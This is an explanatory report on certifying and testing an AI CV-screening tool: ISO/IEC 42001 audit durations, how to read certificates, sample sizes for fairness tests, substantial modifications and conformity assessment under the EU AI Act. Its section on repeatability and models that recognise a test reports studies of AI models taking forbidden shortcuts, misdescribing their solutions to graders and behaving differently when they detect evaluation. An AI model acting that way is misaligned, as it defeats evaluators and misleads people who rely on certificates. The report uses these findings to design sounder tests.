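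If the firm persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or refuses to let the auditors in, the certifier must suspend the certificate. It can then restore the certificate, withdraw it or reduce its scope to exclude the parts that failed.

Recertification in the third year covers the whole management system again and its performance since the last full audit. The firm must correct any major nonconformity before the old certificate expires. If it misses that deadline, the certifier has six months to complete the outstanding work and restore the certificate. After that, the firm needs at least a new stage 2 audit.

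### How long the audit of the CV firm would take

Certifiers measure audits in auditor days of eight hours, so two auditors working for three days use six auditor days. JSA's *JIS Q42006*, the Japanese draft of ISO/IEC 42006, includes the method for calculating how many an audit needs. The certifier counts the people involved in the AI life cycle and looks up a basic time in a table. The count includes contract staff, and part-timers in proportion to their hours, but excludes external service providers. The American accounting firm Sensiba, which has published part of the table in English, advises companies to include third-party vendors, which conflicts with the draft's annex.

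Suppose 40 of the CV firm's 60 employees work on the tool and the rest work in sales and administration. For 26 to 45 people, the basic audit time is 8.5 days for an AI producer, 6 days for a provider or a user, and 11.5 days for an organisation with several roles. The certifier must then adjust this time for the complexity of the management system, and one of the standard's two example methods does so by adding days for particular features. The calculation below treats the firm as a producer that sells only in the EU, where the AI Act classifies the screening of job applications as a high-risk use.

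| Factor | The CV firm | Auditor days |
|---|---|---|
| People in the AI life cycle | 40, at an AI producer | 8.5 |
| Regulatory frameworks | One (the EU) | 0 |
| AI systems in scope | One | 0 |
| High-risk or sensitive systems | One high-risk system | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Third-party contracts | Three | 0 |
| Controls beyond Annex A | None | 0 |
| **Total for stages 1 and 2** | | **9.0 to 10.5** |

If the firm also sold the tool in Japan, the second regulatory framework would add a day. Each third-party contract beyond the fifth and each control beyond Annex A would add 0.1 of a day. The firm's role matters more than any of these. If it hosts the tool and sells subscriptions, the certifier may classify it as both a producer and a provider, which would raise the total to between 12 and 13.5 days. Headcount matters less than role, since including all 60 employees would add only 1.5 days to the original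 total.

The standard's table of adjustments adds audit time for each high-risk system, but one of its worked examples adds none for the company's high-risk system. The example is a company with five people who develop and use AI for medical devices. In JSA's text, it gets 6.5 basic days, plus two for additional regulatory frameworks, one for a second type of AI, 0.3 for third-party contracts and 0.5 for extra controls, for a total of 10.3 days. If the CV firm's high-risk system also added no time, the firm would need only the basic 8.5 days. The example also shows that a tiny company with a complicated system can need as much auditing as a firm several times its size.

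In the other method, the certifier rates the business and its AI on a few scales from 1 to 3, adds up the ratings and looks up a percentage adjustment in a grid. NSAI, the Irish national certifier, describes a similar procedure on its website. The CV firm might score 4 for its business, because it works in a regulated field and applies all the controls. It might score 7 for its AI: 1 for having few systems, 3 for high-risk use and 3 for dependence on the language model's supplier. Both scores fall in the middle of the grid, where the adjustment is zero, so the audit would take 8.5 days despite the top ratings for risk and dependence. If the certifier rated the number of systems as 2 instead of 1, the adjustment would be between 10% and 50%, giving roughly 9.4 to 12.8 days. An employer comparing two certified firms shouldn't assume that the auditors spent similar amounts of time on both.

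Neither method takes direct account of how many people the AI affects. The CV firm's audit would not get longer if the number of applicants rose from ten thousand to ten million. Another worked example is an employer with 10,500 staff that uses AI to track everyone's working hours and efficiency. Only 427 of the staff are involved in the AI life cycle, so the basic time is 11 days, and a second regulatory framework brings the total to 12. The example adds no time for the effect on employees' rights because it treats the system as neither high-risk nor performing a sensitive function. This is questionable, since one of the employer's two sites is in Spain and the EU AI Act lists monitoring workers' performance among its high-risk uses.

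If 9.5 days is a reasonable figure for the CV firm, at least 70% of that time, or about 6.7 days, should normally go on the audit itself and the rest on planning and reporting. A two-day stage 1 could leave less than five days for stage 2. Travel and following up nonconformities take extra time. Surveillance should take about a third of the initial time each year, or just over three days, and recertification at least two thirds, or a little over six. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* also gives a third for surveillance, and reports that these audits last from two days to more than five. If the CV firm releases a new version every month, its auditors will have about three days a year to cover 12 releases and everything else they have to check, so they will probably follow only two or three releases in detail.

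### How to read the certificate

The scope statement deserves the most attention. Suppose the CV firm also sells an assistant that schedules interviews. A narrow certificate might cover "provision of the interview-scheduling assistant by the customer support team, Dublin". A broad one might cover "design, development and provision of AI systems for recruitment, including CV screening and interview scheduling, at all offices". Both would show the same standard, certifier's logo and kind of expiry date, but only the broad one would help an employer who wants to buy the CV tool.

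The scope of a certificate also matters when the holder is a large company. Konfirmity reports that Microsoft's certified products include GitHub Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot. A customer for another Microsoft product would have to check whether the certificate covers it.

The reader should also check the scope statement for the organisation's role. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the audit programme to identify the client's roles, but its certificate template has no separate field for them. A company certified only as a user of AI may have good rules for how its staff use chatbots, but that is little evidence of how it builds its own products. The sites matter too, since the team that trains and tests the model may work in an office that the certificate doesn't list.

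The certificate must state which version of the statement of applicability the certifier relied on, but the CV firm doesn't have to publish the statement. An employer can ask the firm for a copy and check that the version matches. If the firm refuses, the employer won't know which of the controls the firm applies.

A certificate must show the certifier's name and logo, but an accreditation body's mark is optional, so a certificate without one may still come from an accredited certifier. If there is a mark, the reader should check that the accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001. A suspended certificate looks exactly like a valid one, so it is worth asking the certifier about its status. Certifiers must tell anyone who asks whether a particular certificate is still valid and what its scope is, though in exceptional cases a client can have this information restricted, for instance for security reasons.

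Finally, the certificate must state that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services. The CV firm may advertise that it has a certified AI management system if it identifies the standard and the certifier, but it may not put the certification mark on the tool or imply that the tool itself is certified.

### Who holds certificates

AWS announced in November 2024 that it was the first major cloud provider with accredited certification to ISO/IEC 42001, and Anthropic followed in January 2025, according to Konfirmity. Both dates are before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, so a customer might ask how the certifiers have since adapted their surveillance audits to it. Konfirmity says few organisations are certified. It sells compliance services and so has an interest in making early certification seem like a distinction, but the slow start of accreditation in some countries supports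 its claim.

In Japan, ISMS-AC began offering accreditation for AI management systems on 8 July 2025, the day after ISO/IEC 42006 was published. ISMS-AC (2026) reports that it accredited the first two certifiers on 14 January 2026, and Hamamoto identifies them as SGS Japan and TÜV Rheinland Japan. By comparison, 8,470 organisations held information-security certificates under ISMS-AC's accreditation at its latest year-end count, up from 144 in the first year of its data.

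Company announcements can't show how many ISO/IEC 42001 certificates exist worldwide, because they come mostly from organisations that want publicity. A reliable total would have to come from ISO's survey of certificates or from accreditation registers. Even that total wouldn't show how much of each organisation's AI the certificates cover, since a single certificate may cover one small team or dozens of products.

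### How a certificate can mislead

A certificate's scope may leave out a firm's riskiest product. The CV firm could certify the team behind its scheduling assistant, but not the team behind its CV tool, and still call itself "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on its website. Defenders of certification can reply that an accredited audit should prevent this. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certifier to make sure the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The firm must also address the points where certified work depends on other teams or companies. So if the firm certified the CV tool but excluded the people who test it, the auditors should object.

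The reply is weaker if the firm excludes the whole product from the certificate's scope. A single department can be certified, and a firm breaks no rule by holding a certificate that accurately describes one harmless product. The fault is then in how the firm advertises the certificate. Certifiers must act on misleading claims, and surveillance auditors check how clients refer to their certificates, but a customer who reads the scope statement will find the problem sooner.

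Weak reasons for excluding controls are harder to spot, because they appear only in the statement of applicability. "Not applicable, as our supplier handles this" is a typical warning sign if the client adapts what the supplier delivers. Auditors must confirm that the client has used its risk assessment to identify the necessary controls, so they should challenge such an entry. But if the risk assessment has the same gap, the two documents will be consistent, and the auditors will need to know enough about the technology to see what is missing from both. Clients also have a small financial incentive to exclude controls, because under the scoring method, having fewer controls than Annex A lowers the score for the business, which can make the audit shorter and cheaper.

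A firm can also have excellent documents that nobody uses. Typical signs are records that all date from the month before the audit, impact assessments with identical wording for different products, and developers who have never heard of the release procedure. Stage 2 exists largely to catch this, since auditors have to confirm that the client follows its own policies and procedures. They have a good chance of catching it if they, not the client, choose which releases to check and whom to interview. However, the client knows the audit dates in advance and can prepare a few weeks of good records.

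According to the AIQI Consortium, a new organisation may be able to obtain a certificate before it is fully operational if it can show evidence of suitable policies, procedures and governance. Auditors then have little actual practice to sample, so a buyer should treat the certificate mainly as evidence of good plans until at least the first surveillance audit.

An accredited auditor therefore has grounds under the rules to object to most of these faults. Evidence from older management-system standards bears on how often auditors object in practice. An employer can reduce the uncertainty by asking the CV firm for its latest impact assessment and the release record for the version on offer. A firm that follows its own procedures should have both, though it may want a confidentiality agreement before sharing them. Employers and rejected applicants can also complain to the certifier, which must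 consider whether the management system is working and can send auditors at short notice or unannounced.

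## Testing an AI system against stated requirements, before release and after changes

An auditor can certify the CV firm's management system without running the tool. Someone has to test version 4.2 to find out whether it is accurate, robust or fair, but those terms are too imprecise to test against.

Suppose two laboratories must check that version 4.2 treats men and women fairly. One runs 500 past applications through the tool and finds that the share of men shortlisted is six percentage points higher than the share of women. The other copies a set of CVs, replaces the men's first names with women's, and finds that the scores hardly change. Both laboratories have worked competently but measured different things, so the firm can advertise whichever result it prefers.

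### Turning a word into a requirement

Two laboratories can test a system in the same way only if the requirement specifies the property, the metric, the test population (the cases for which the result should hold), the threshold and the permitted uncertainty. The table specifies these for the CV tool, using invented numbers. An applicant is "shortlisted" if the tool ranks them in the top 20% for a vacancy.

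| | Accurate | Robust | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | The tool shortlists the strongest applicants | A CV's layout doesn't affect the outcome | An applicant's first name doesn't affect the outcome |
| Metric | Share of applicants whom two recruiters both put in the top 10%, but whom the tool leaves off the shortlist | Share of CVs whose outcome changes when the laboratory converts them to a two-column layout | Share of CVs whose outcome changes when the laboratory swaps a common Irish man's name for one typical of another group |
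| Test population | English-language applications for office jobs in Ireland in the past 12 months | The same | The same, tested separately for five groups |
| Threshold | Below 10% | Below 1% | Below 1% in each group |
| Permitted uncertainty | 95% confidence that the true rate is below the threshold | The same | The same |

In the last row, one failure in 200 cases gives an observed rate of 0.5%, which is below the 1% threshold. But with so few cases, the true rate could easily be above 2%. A laboratory that compares only the observed rate with the threshold will therefore pass tools that a laboratory using confidence limits would not.

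Even with this table, the laboratories could disagree unless they also use the same job descriptions, the same settings for the language model and the same rule for a CV whose ranking changes from one run to the next, as can happen with language models. The rule could be to run every CV five times and take the majority outcome, or, more strictly, to count any change as a failure, and either works if the scheme owner writes it down.

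Someone has to decide what failure rate is acceptable, because statistics can't determine it. At an employer with 10,000 applicants a year, a 1% failure rate means that the outcome for up to 100 people depended on a name or a page layout.

The fairness requirement is also narrow. Changing first names won't reveal whether the tool marks down career breaks, which are more common among women. To detect that, a laboratory would have to compare shortlisting rates for equally qualified men and women, as in the firm's own two-percentage-point objective. This costs much more. If the tool shortlists about 20% of applicants and the sample shows no difference between the sexes, the laboratory needs roughly 2,170 men and as many women to show with 95% confidence that neither group is ahead by two points. If the sample shows a one-point difference, it needs about 8,660 of each. Recruiters would also have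 to judge every applicant's qualifications. The firm will understandably prefer the name test, so an employer should ask which of the two tests was used when a certificate calls the tool "fair".

### Which test standards exist

Published standards help more with vocabulary and procedure than with pass marks. The bibliography of ISO/IEC's 2024 draft guidance on AI schemes includes ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model that names and organises the properties of AI systems, ISO/IEC 25040, on how to run a software evaluation, and ISO/IEC 25012, on data quality. ISO/IEC 24029-2 is closer to a test method. It covers the use of formal methods, meaning mathematical proof, to assess the robustness of neural networks. A proof can cover every input within a defined range instead of a sample, but it is hard to obtain for a large language model, and a range such as "any reasonable CV" is hard to define mathematically.

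In Europe, CEN-CENELEC's technical report on AI conformity assessment reviews testing, measurement and metrics, but doesn't set a test for any particular kind of system. Its chapter on gaps covers the difficulty of turning definitions into something assessors can apply, and terms that different documents define differently. The owner of a CV-screening scheme will therefore probably have to write most of the test.

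### How many cases a claim needs

The arithmetic is simplest when the laboratory observes no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that one case passes is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent cases all pass is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, the laboratory needs enough cases to bring that chance down to 5% or less:

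*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a failure rate below 1%, the formula gives 298.1, so the laboratory needs 299 cases. For a rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995, about ten times as many.

These numbers apply to a single claim. The CV tool's fairness requirement contains five claims, one for each group. A test of 299 cases spread over all five groups would support only a claim about the average, which could hide a bad result for one group.

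| Failure rate to rule out | One claim | Five groups, 95% confidence for each | Five groups, 95% confidence that all five claims hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 299 | 1,495 | 2,295 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 14,975 | 23,015 |

The figures in the last column are higher because a 5% risk of error for each of five groups can add up to as much as 25% overall. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the laboratory allows only 1% for each group, which requires 459 cases per group at the lower standard and 4,603 at the higher one.

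The laboratory can create cases for the name test by altering real CVs, but to make a separate accuracy claim for each group, it needs real applicants from that group. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, finding 299 of its members means going through about 15,000 applications.

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good tools. If the tool's true failure rate is 0.1%, ten times better than required, it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 cases. Across five groups of that size, the chance of at least one failure is 78%. A laboratory can reduce this risk by allowing a few failures and testing more cases. To support a failure rate below 1%, it needs 473 cases if it allows one failure and 628 if it allows two. With 628 cases per group, or 3,140 in all, the same tool would pass in all five groups about 88% of the time.

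The scheme must set these numbers before the test starts. A tool whose true failure rate is exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 299 cases without a failure. If the firm can try again with a new sample each time the tool fails the test, the tool has a 22% chance of passing within five attempts. The laboratory should therefore report every attempt, including failed ones.

### When the cases are not what the formula assumes

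The formula assumes that the cases are independent and that they come from the use the certificate describes. Both assumptions fail easily.

Suppose a laboratory draws 300 applications from ten vacancies, 30 from each. Applications for the same job resemble one another, and the tool compares them all with the same job description, so one badly worded description can cause many failures in the same cluster. To allow for this, statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cases per cluster and ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a cluster are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.9, so the 300 applications provide about as much information as 77 independent ones. If none of them fails, the laboratory can claim a failure rate below about 3.8%, rather than the 1% it could claim if all 300 were independent.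 Running one CV 300 times is even less informative, because it shows only how the tool handles that CV.

Test cases that represent real use are hard to collect. Invented CVs tend to be tidier than real ones. Last year's applications cover only the jobs that last year's employers offered, and the next customer may recruit for others. If the firm picks the cases, it can leave out the difficult ones, perhaps unintentionally. Cases that have been public for long enough may be in the language model's training data. A larger sample does not correct any of these faults, because it only measures the wrong population more precisely.

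### Whether results repeat

Many fields check their laboratories through proficiency testing, in which several laboratories test the same item and compare results. CEN-CENELEC lists providing such tests and producing reference materials among the activities around accreditation. An organiser could send five laboratories the same version of the CV tool and the same sealed set of applications. Until someone runs such an exercise for a given AI test, a buyer has little reason to assume that two laboratories would agree, and the recent evidence on prompts and versions suggests that they might not.

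*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gave AI agents a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". With the same line, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Under a scheme that allowed shortcuts in up to 10% of runs, Fable 5.2 would pass if the laboratory included the line and fail if it didn't. A laboratory that had checked the line's effect only on Fable 5.1 might reasonably have concluded that it didn't matter.

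The experiment took a couple of days and covers a single task for this comparison, and its author calls it very tentative. It also shows how a grading error can arise. When peralice ran a wider set of tests, the runs that the automatic graders had marked as cheating at first looked like false alarms, because the model described its work convincingly. Closer inspection showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions. Two laboratories could report different failure rates for identical outputs if one of them believed the model's explanations.

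*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. In the tests, an agent working on a long task meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

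This result may differ from peralice's because the line in that experiment mentioned that the benchmark measured *behaviour*, which partly revealed its purpose. If so, a test protocol needs to keep constant everything in the prompt from which a model could guess what the laboratory is testing for. Both studies deal with agents carrying out long tasks, however, and a language model that scores CVs has fewer ways to act on a guess. A scheme owner could cheaply check whether the wording matters for such a tool by running the name test with several versions of the prompt and reporting the worst result.

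### Models that recognise a test

The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models before their release. Its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that developers can't yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended, so people need to be able to monitor what the agents do in use. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A buyer therefore shouldn't count on monitoring after release to catch everything that a test missed. The tests themselves are less informative if a model can recognise them, and Hsu and Arnesen note that models often do. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went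 from almost no awareness of being tested to near the American level in a few months.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes evidence on this from Anthropic's own report on its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Reviewers with tools for reading the model's internal states examined transcripts of automated audits. In 43% of them, they linked the model's sense of being tested to a concrete choice it made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives neither the size nor the direction of the effect, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the test results. They also can't assume that a model behaves better when it thinks someone is checking, because OpenAI's six models did worse.

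According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the evaluation company Apollo Research declined to draw conclusions about the alignment of early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Apollo saw so much awareness in the model that it was being tested that the company doubted it could learn much about alignment without substantial further experiments.

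A certificate based on behaviour under test therefore supports a narrower claim than its wording may suggest. It shows only that the system met the requirement in conditions that its model could perhaps distinguish from ordinary use. Running 2,995 recognisable tests instead of 299 doesn't solve this, because the extra tests are no more like real use. How much this matters depends on the property being tested. A language model probably wouldn't read two-column CVs any better if it detected a test. It could easily score applicants more evenly if it detected a bias check, though, and two CVs that arrive together and differ only in the name are an obvious one.

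The laboratory can make that check harder for the CV tool to recognise. With an employer's agreement, it could slip altered copies into the live stream of applications, one at a time and days apart, and remove them before a recruiter sees the list. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, examined models' ability to distinguish evaluation from deployment. The laboratory could also measure recognition directly by asking the tool's underlying model to sort real applications from test ones. If the model does no better than guessing, recognition is a smaller concern.

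Where doubt remains, a stricter test limit leaves some room for error. Apollo Research (2026) points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires safety margins in decisions about whether a risk is acceptable, and methods that reduce the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators. A scheme owner could similarly test the CV tool against a limit of 0.3% to support a certificate for 1%. This would raise the number of cases the tool must pass without a failure from 299 to 998. The margin is a guess unless the laboratory has compared test results with results from live use, as OpenAI has started to do routinely for its own safety evaluations.

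### When a changed system needs a new assessment

All these results are for the version the laboratory tested. The CV firm will soon release another version, and its supplier can change the language model without asking the firm.

Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act (European Union, 2024), a high-risk system that has already gone through a conformity assessment needs a new one after a *substantial modification*, even if only the current user will continue to use it. Article 3(23) defines this as a change, made after the system is on the market or in service, that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it. The European Union's *Article 96 Guidelines from the Commission on the implementation of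 this Regulation* requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on the term and refers to this definition.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn in use don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, at the time of the initial assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. The European Union's *Recital 128* (2024) describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" and says that the provider must also have assessed the changes in advance. A supplier's replacement of one language model with another isn't this kind of learning, so the CV firm probably can't rely on the exception. It can still rely on the definition of a substantial modification, which excludes changes foreseen or planned in the initial assessment.

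A case in CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, is close to the CV firm's situation. A retailer buys a system assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. It then uses the system to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds an analysis of video recordings. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment didn't anticipate it. The paper then gives four less obvious variants:

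- The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies, not only entry-level jobs.
- It retrains the system regularly on the latest 12 months of applications, which may slightly shift performance between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlisting cut-off, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model, with a significant effect on accuracy.

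The first variant looks the most like a new intended purpose, since the original assessment named entry-level jobs. The settings are a harder case because a vendor that offers a slider for the cut-off has presumably foreseen that customers will move it, but may have tested only one position. For the replaced model, CERRE's answer depends on what the initial assessment anticipated. CERRE concludes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define that assessment.

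A firm could abuse that choice by writing in its initial assessment that it "may replace the language model with newer versions from time to time" and then arguing that every replacement was foreseen. But nobody can assess a model that doesn't exist yet. A plan should carry weight only if it specifies what may change, which tests the new version must pass, and what the firm will do if that version fails. The Commission's guidelines could settle how much detail a plan needs. The Commission was still preparing them when CERRE published its paper in June 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since postponed the high-risk obligations, which gives the Commission more time to finish the guidelines.

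Changing one system can also impair another that uses its output. In another of CERRE's cases, a hospital's risk-scoring system gets a planned update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. A ward alarm that uses those scores then operates outside the range for which its maker validated it, and may perform worse even though nobody has changed the alarm itself. If the CV tool's scores feed the firm's interview-scheduling assistant, testing the CV tool alone would miss a similar fault.

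Voluntary schemes have no settled rule for how far a patch can go before the system needs reassessment. ISO/IEC's 2024 guidance says this is probably "a matter of degree". One option it gives is to require each scheme owner to state its own rule. That would at least make owners think about updates, but two schemes could then treat the same patch in opposite ways. A rule that was too strict would also be dangerous, because a firm might delay a security fix to avoid paying for a new test.

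### Periodic or continuous reassessment

The same draft distinguishes periodic surveillance from continuous surveillance. Under a yearly test, an independent laboratory might examine only one of the CV firm's 12 releases. Under continuous surveillance, an automated test could run on every release, and the assessment body could monitor results from the live service. The draft notes that schemes for manufactured goods already do something similar during production, but it does not settle how much of that practice would apply to AI.

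If continuous testing reuses the same cases, the developers will sooner or later tune the tool to them, so the body needs a supply of fresh cases that the firm never sees. Frequent tests also produce frequent false alarms. A tool with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes the five-group test with 628 cases per group about 88% of the time, as calculated above, but over 12 monthly releases it has a 79% chance of failing at least once. A workable compromise is to allow one retest, on a larger sample fixed in advance, because suspending the certificate at every failure would punish good firms and allowing unlimited retests would soon let bad ones pass.

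It is probably best to run a short automated test on every release of the CV tool, and a full independent test once a year and after any change outside the plan. The short test will catch a release that has gone badly wrong, but it won't prove that the failure rate is below 1%.

### One update, from notice to decision

Suppose the supplier announces in March that it will switch off the language model behind version 4.2 on 30 June. The firm builds version 4.3 on the replacement. The certificate covers version 4.2, and the scheme has the following rules:

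| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| The change is within the plan and the new version passes the release test | Keep the certificate and add the new version to it |
| The change is outside the plan, or the new version fails the release test | Run the full test before adding the new version |
| The new version fails the full test and the firm keeps the certified version in service | Keep the certificate for the old version only |
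| Customers are using a version that failed the full test or never had it | Suspend the certificate |

The assessment body starts with the intended purpose, which hasn't changed. Version 4.3 still helps recruiters with English-language applications for office jobs in Ireland. The body then reads the plan, which allows the firm to retrain the scoring component on newer applications and to accept minor fixes from the supplier. The plan doesn't mention a new language model, so version 4.3 needs the full test.

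The laboratory draws a fresh sample and runs the name test on 628 CVs for each of the five groups, allowing two failures per group. Four groups have no more than two failures. With Polish names, the outcome changes for nine CVs, or 1.4%. The true rate for that group is probably between about 0.75% and 2.5%, so the test doesn't prove that it is above 1%. But certifying version 4.3 would assure employers that the rate is below 1%, and the results don't support that. The body refuses to add version 4.3 to the certificate, which stays in force for version 4.2 as long as customers use that version.

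The firm finds that the new model gives weight to names that the old one ignored, and in version 4.4 it removes names before scoring. The laboratory needs another 3,140 CVs to test this version. It can't reuse the nine failed CVs as evidence, because the firm has now seen them, and it can't test only the Polish names, because the fix affects every application. If version 4.4 passes before 30 June, the body adds it to the certificate, and employers can move straight from version 4.2 to 4.4. If it isn't ready, the firm has to take the tool offline or move its customers to version 4.3. If it moves them to 4.3, the body suspends the certificate and the firm has to tell employers why.

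The Act sets no 1% limit, but the failed test is good evidence that the change affected version 4.3's compliance. Since the change was also unplanned, the firm should treat version 4.3 as a substantial modification and not put it into service without a new conformity assessment. It is less clear whether version 4.4 is a substantial modification. The firm could argue that version 4.4 passes every test, so the change left compliance intact and wasn't substantial. An authority could answer that replacing the language model did affect compliance, and that a redesign was needed to restore it. The firm can avoid the same argument next time by adding supplier replacements to its plan, with the full test as a condition of release.

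## The assessment the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market. For a CV-screening tool, the firm carries out the assessment itself, and no outside body has to test the tool, read its documentation or issue a certificate. Version 4.3 of the CV tool could be a substantial modification only because the firm had already assessed an earlier version. A company that sells remote face recognition will probably need a notified body, and makers of diagnostic software have to fit the AI requirements into the assessment they already need under medical-device law.

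### From classification to the CE marking

The provider first works out whether its system is high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the July 2026 changes marked, gives the current rules. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a product regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices, or a safety component of one. The AI is high-risk only if the product law also requires a third party to assess the product. Since July 2026, AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

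Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, gives CV-sorting software as an example.

A provider can claim an exemption for an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment. A system that profiles people can never have the exemption. This rules out the CV firm's tool, even though recruiters make the final choice, because scoring applicants on how well they would do a job is profiling as data protection law defines it. A program that only converted CVs to a common layout might qualify, but its provider would still have to write down its reasoning before the launch and register the program. Since the Omnibus, the public entry no longer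 needs a summary of that reasoning, though authorities can still ask for it.

A provider of a high-risk system must then meet Articles 8 to 15, which cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logs, instructions for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act lets the provider set most of the numerical limits. Article 9, for example, requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The name test with its 1% limit would fit that description, as would one with a 3% limit if the firm could justify it. The provider also needs a quality management system under Article 17.

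The CV firm needs help from its language model's supplier to do all this. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give so that the firm can comply. The Omnibus made a breach of this duty punishable by a fine, which strengthens the firm's position in the negotiation. As a small or medium-sized company, the firm may also use a simplified form for its technical documentation, which any notified body involved must accept. It may simplify parts of its quality system too, if it has no partner or linked companies.

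Once the system and its documentation are ready, the provider follows one of the assessment routes in Article 43. If the system passes, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, thereby taking responsibility for the system's compliance, and keeps the declaration available to authorities for ten years. It then affixes the CE marking, in digital form if it supplies the system digitally. The provider must also register most Annex III systems in an EU database before launch. Providers of AI for critical infrastructure register nationally instead, and entries for police and migration systems go into a non-public section of the database.

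Employers could easily mistake the CE marking for a sign of outside approval. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number appears beside the marking. The CV tool's marking will have no number, because under the present rules no notified body can assess it.

### When the obligations start

These obligations apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in Annex I products. Most were originally due to apply in August 2026. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the official text of the Omnibus, attribute the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment arrangements.

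The delay covers the Act's classification rules, system requirements and provider duties, but not Article 43, which is in a different section and formally applied from August 2026. A provider can therefore presumably start an assessment early if it finds a notified body ready to do it, but it has no duty to complete one until the classification rules apply.

Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act's high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly after it. A company that has lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model before then can keep selling others without a new certificate as long as the design stays the same. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

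The exemption gives companies a reason to launch in November 2027 and then change as little as possible. This would be a poor plan for the CV firm because it releases updates often. The firm might argue that small updates leave the design intact, but that would be hard to argue for a new language model under the same interface. The exemption benefits makers of stable systems much more, and it could leave some employers using unassessed tools for years.

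### Internal control: the CV tool

Employment is the fourth area in Annex III, and Article 43(2) prescribes internal control for areas two to eight. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex VI*, a reprint of the procedure, takes up less than a page. The provider makes three checks:

- that its quality management system complies with Article 17;
- that the technical documentation shows the system meets Articles 8 to 15;
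- that the way it designed and developed the system, and its plan for monitoring the system after sale, match the documentation.

For version 4.2, the second check means comparing the file with the requirements. If the file records two changed outcomes in 628 CVs for each group in the name test, someone has to decide whether that is good enough for people applying for office jobs in Ireland. The third check is whether the file is true. If it states that developers run the name test before every release, the firm should find the test record for version 4.2. If it states that employers report odd rankings, there should be a working address for those reports.

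Annex VI doesn't specify who in the firm should make these checks, so the developer who wrote the scoring component could approve it. The Act doesn't require the separate, accredited in-house department that ILNAS wanted for some first-party assessments. A sensible firm would still give the job to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on launching on time, and keep a record of that person's objections.

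The procedure ends with the firm's own declaration. There is no certificate to expire, so the assessment stands until a substantial modification requires another. The firm cannot opt for a notified body's review, because Article 43(2) offers no alternative to self-assessment. It can pay for a voluntary certificate of the kinds described earlier, which an employer may well value, but this would not replace the firm's own assessment.

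### Notified-body review: remote face recognition

A security company might sell a system that compares the faces of people entering a stadium with photographs of banned supporters. Even if data protection law allows a stadium to use it, the system performs remote biometric identification, which belongs to the first area of Annex III. An office door that checks an employee's face against the photograph on their own badge would not fall into this category, because it only confirms that people are who they claim to be.

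Biometrics is the only area of Annex III in which a provider may need a notified body. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, the provider applies to that body with its technical documentation, a description of its quality management system and a list of the AI systems that the quality system covers. It must also state that it has not made the same application to another notified body, so it can't apply to two at once and choose the more favourable decision.

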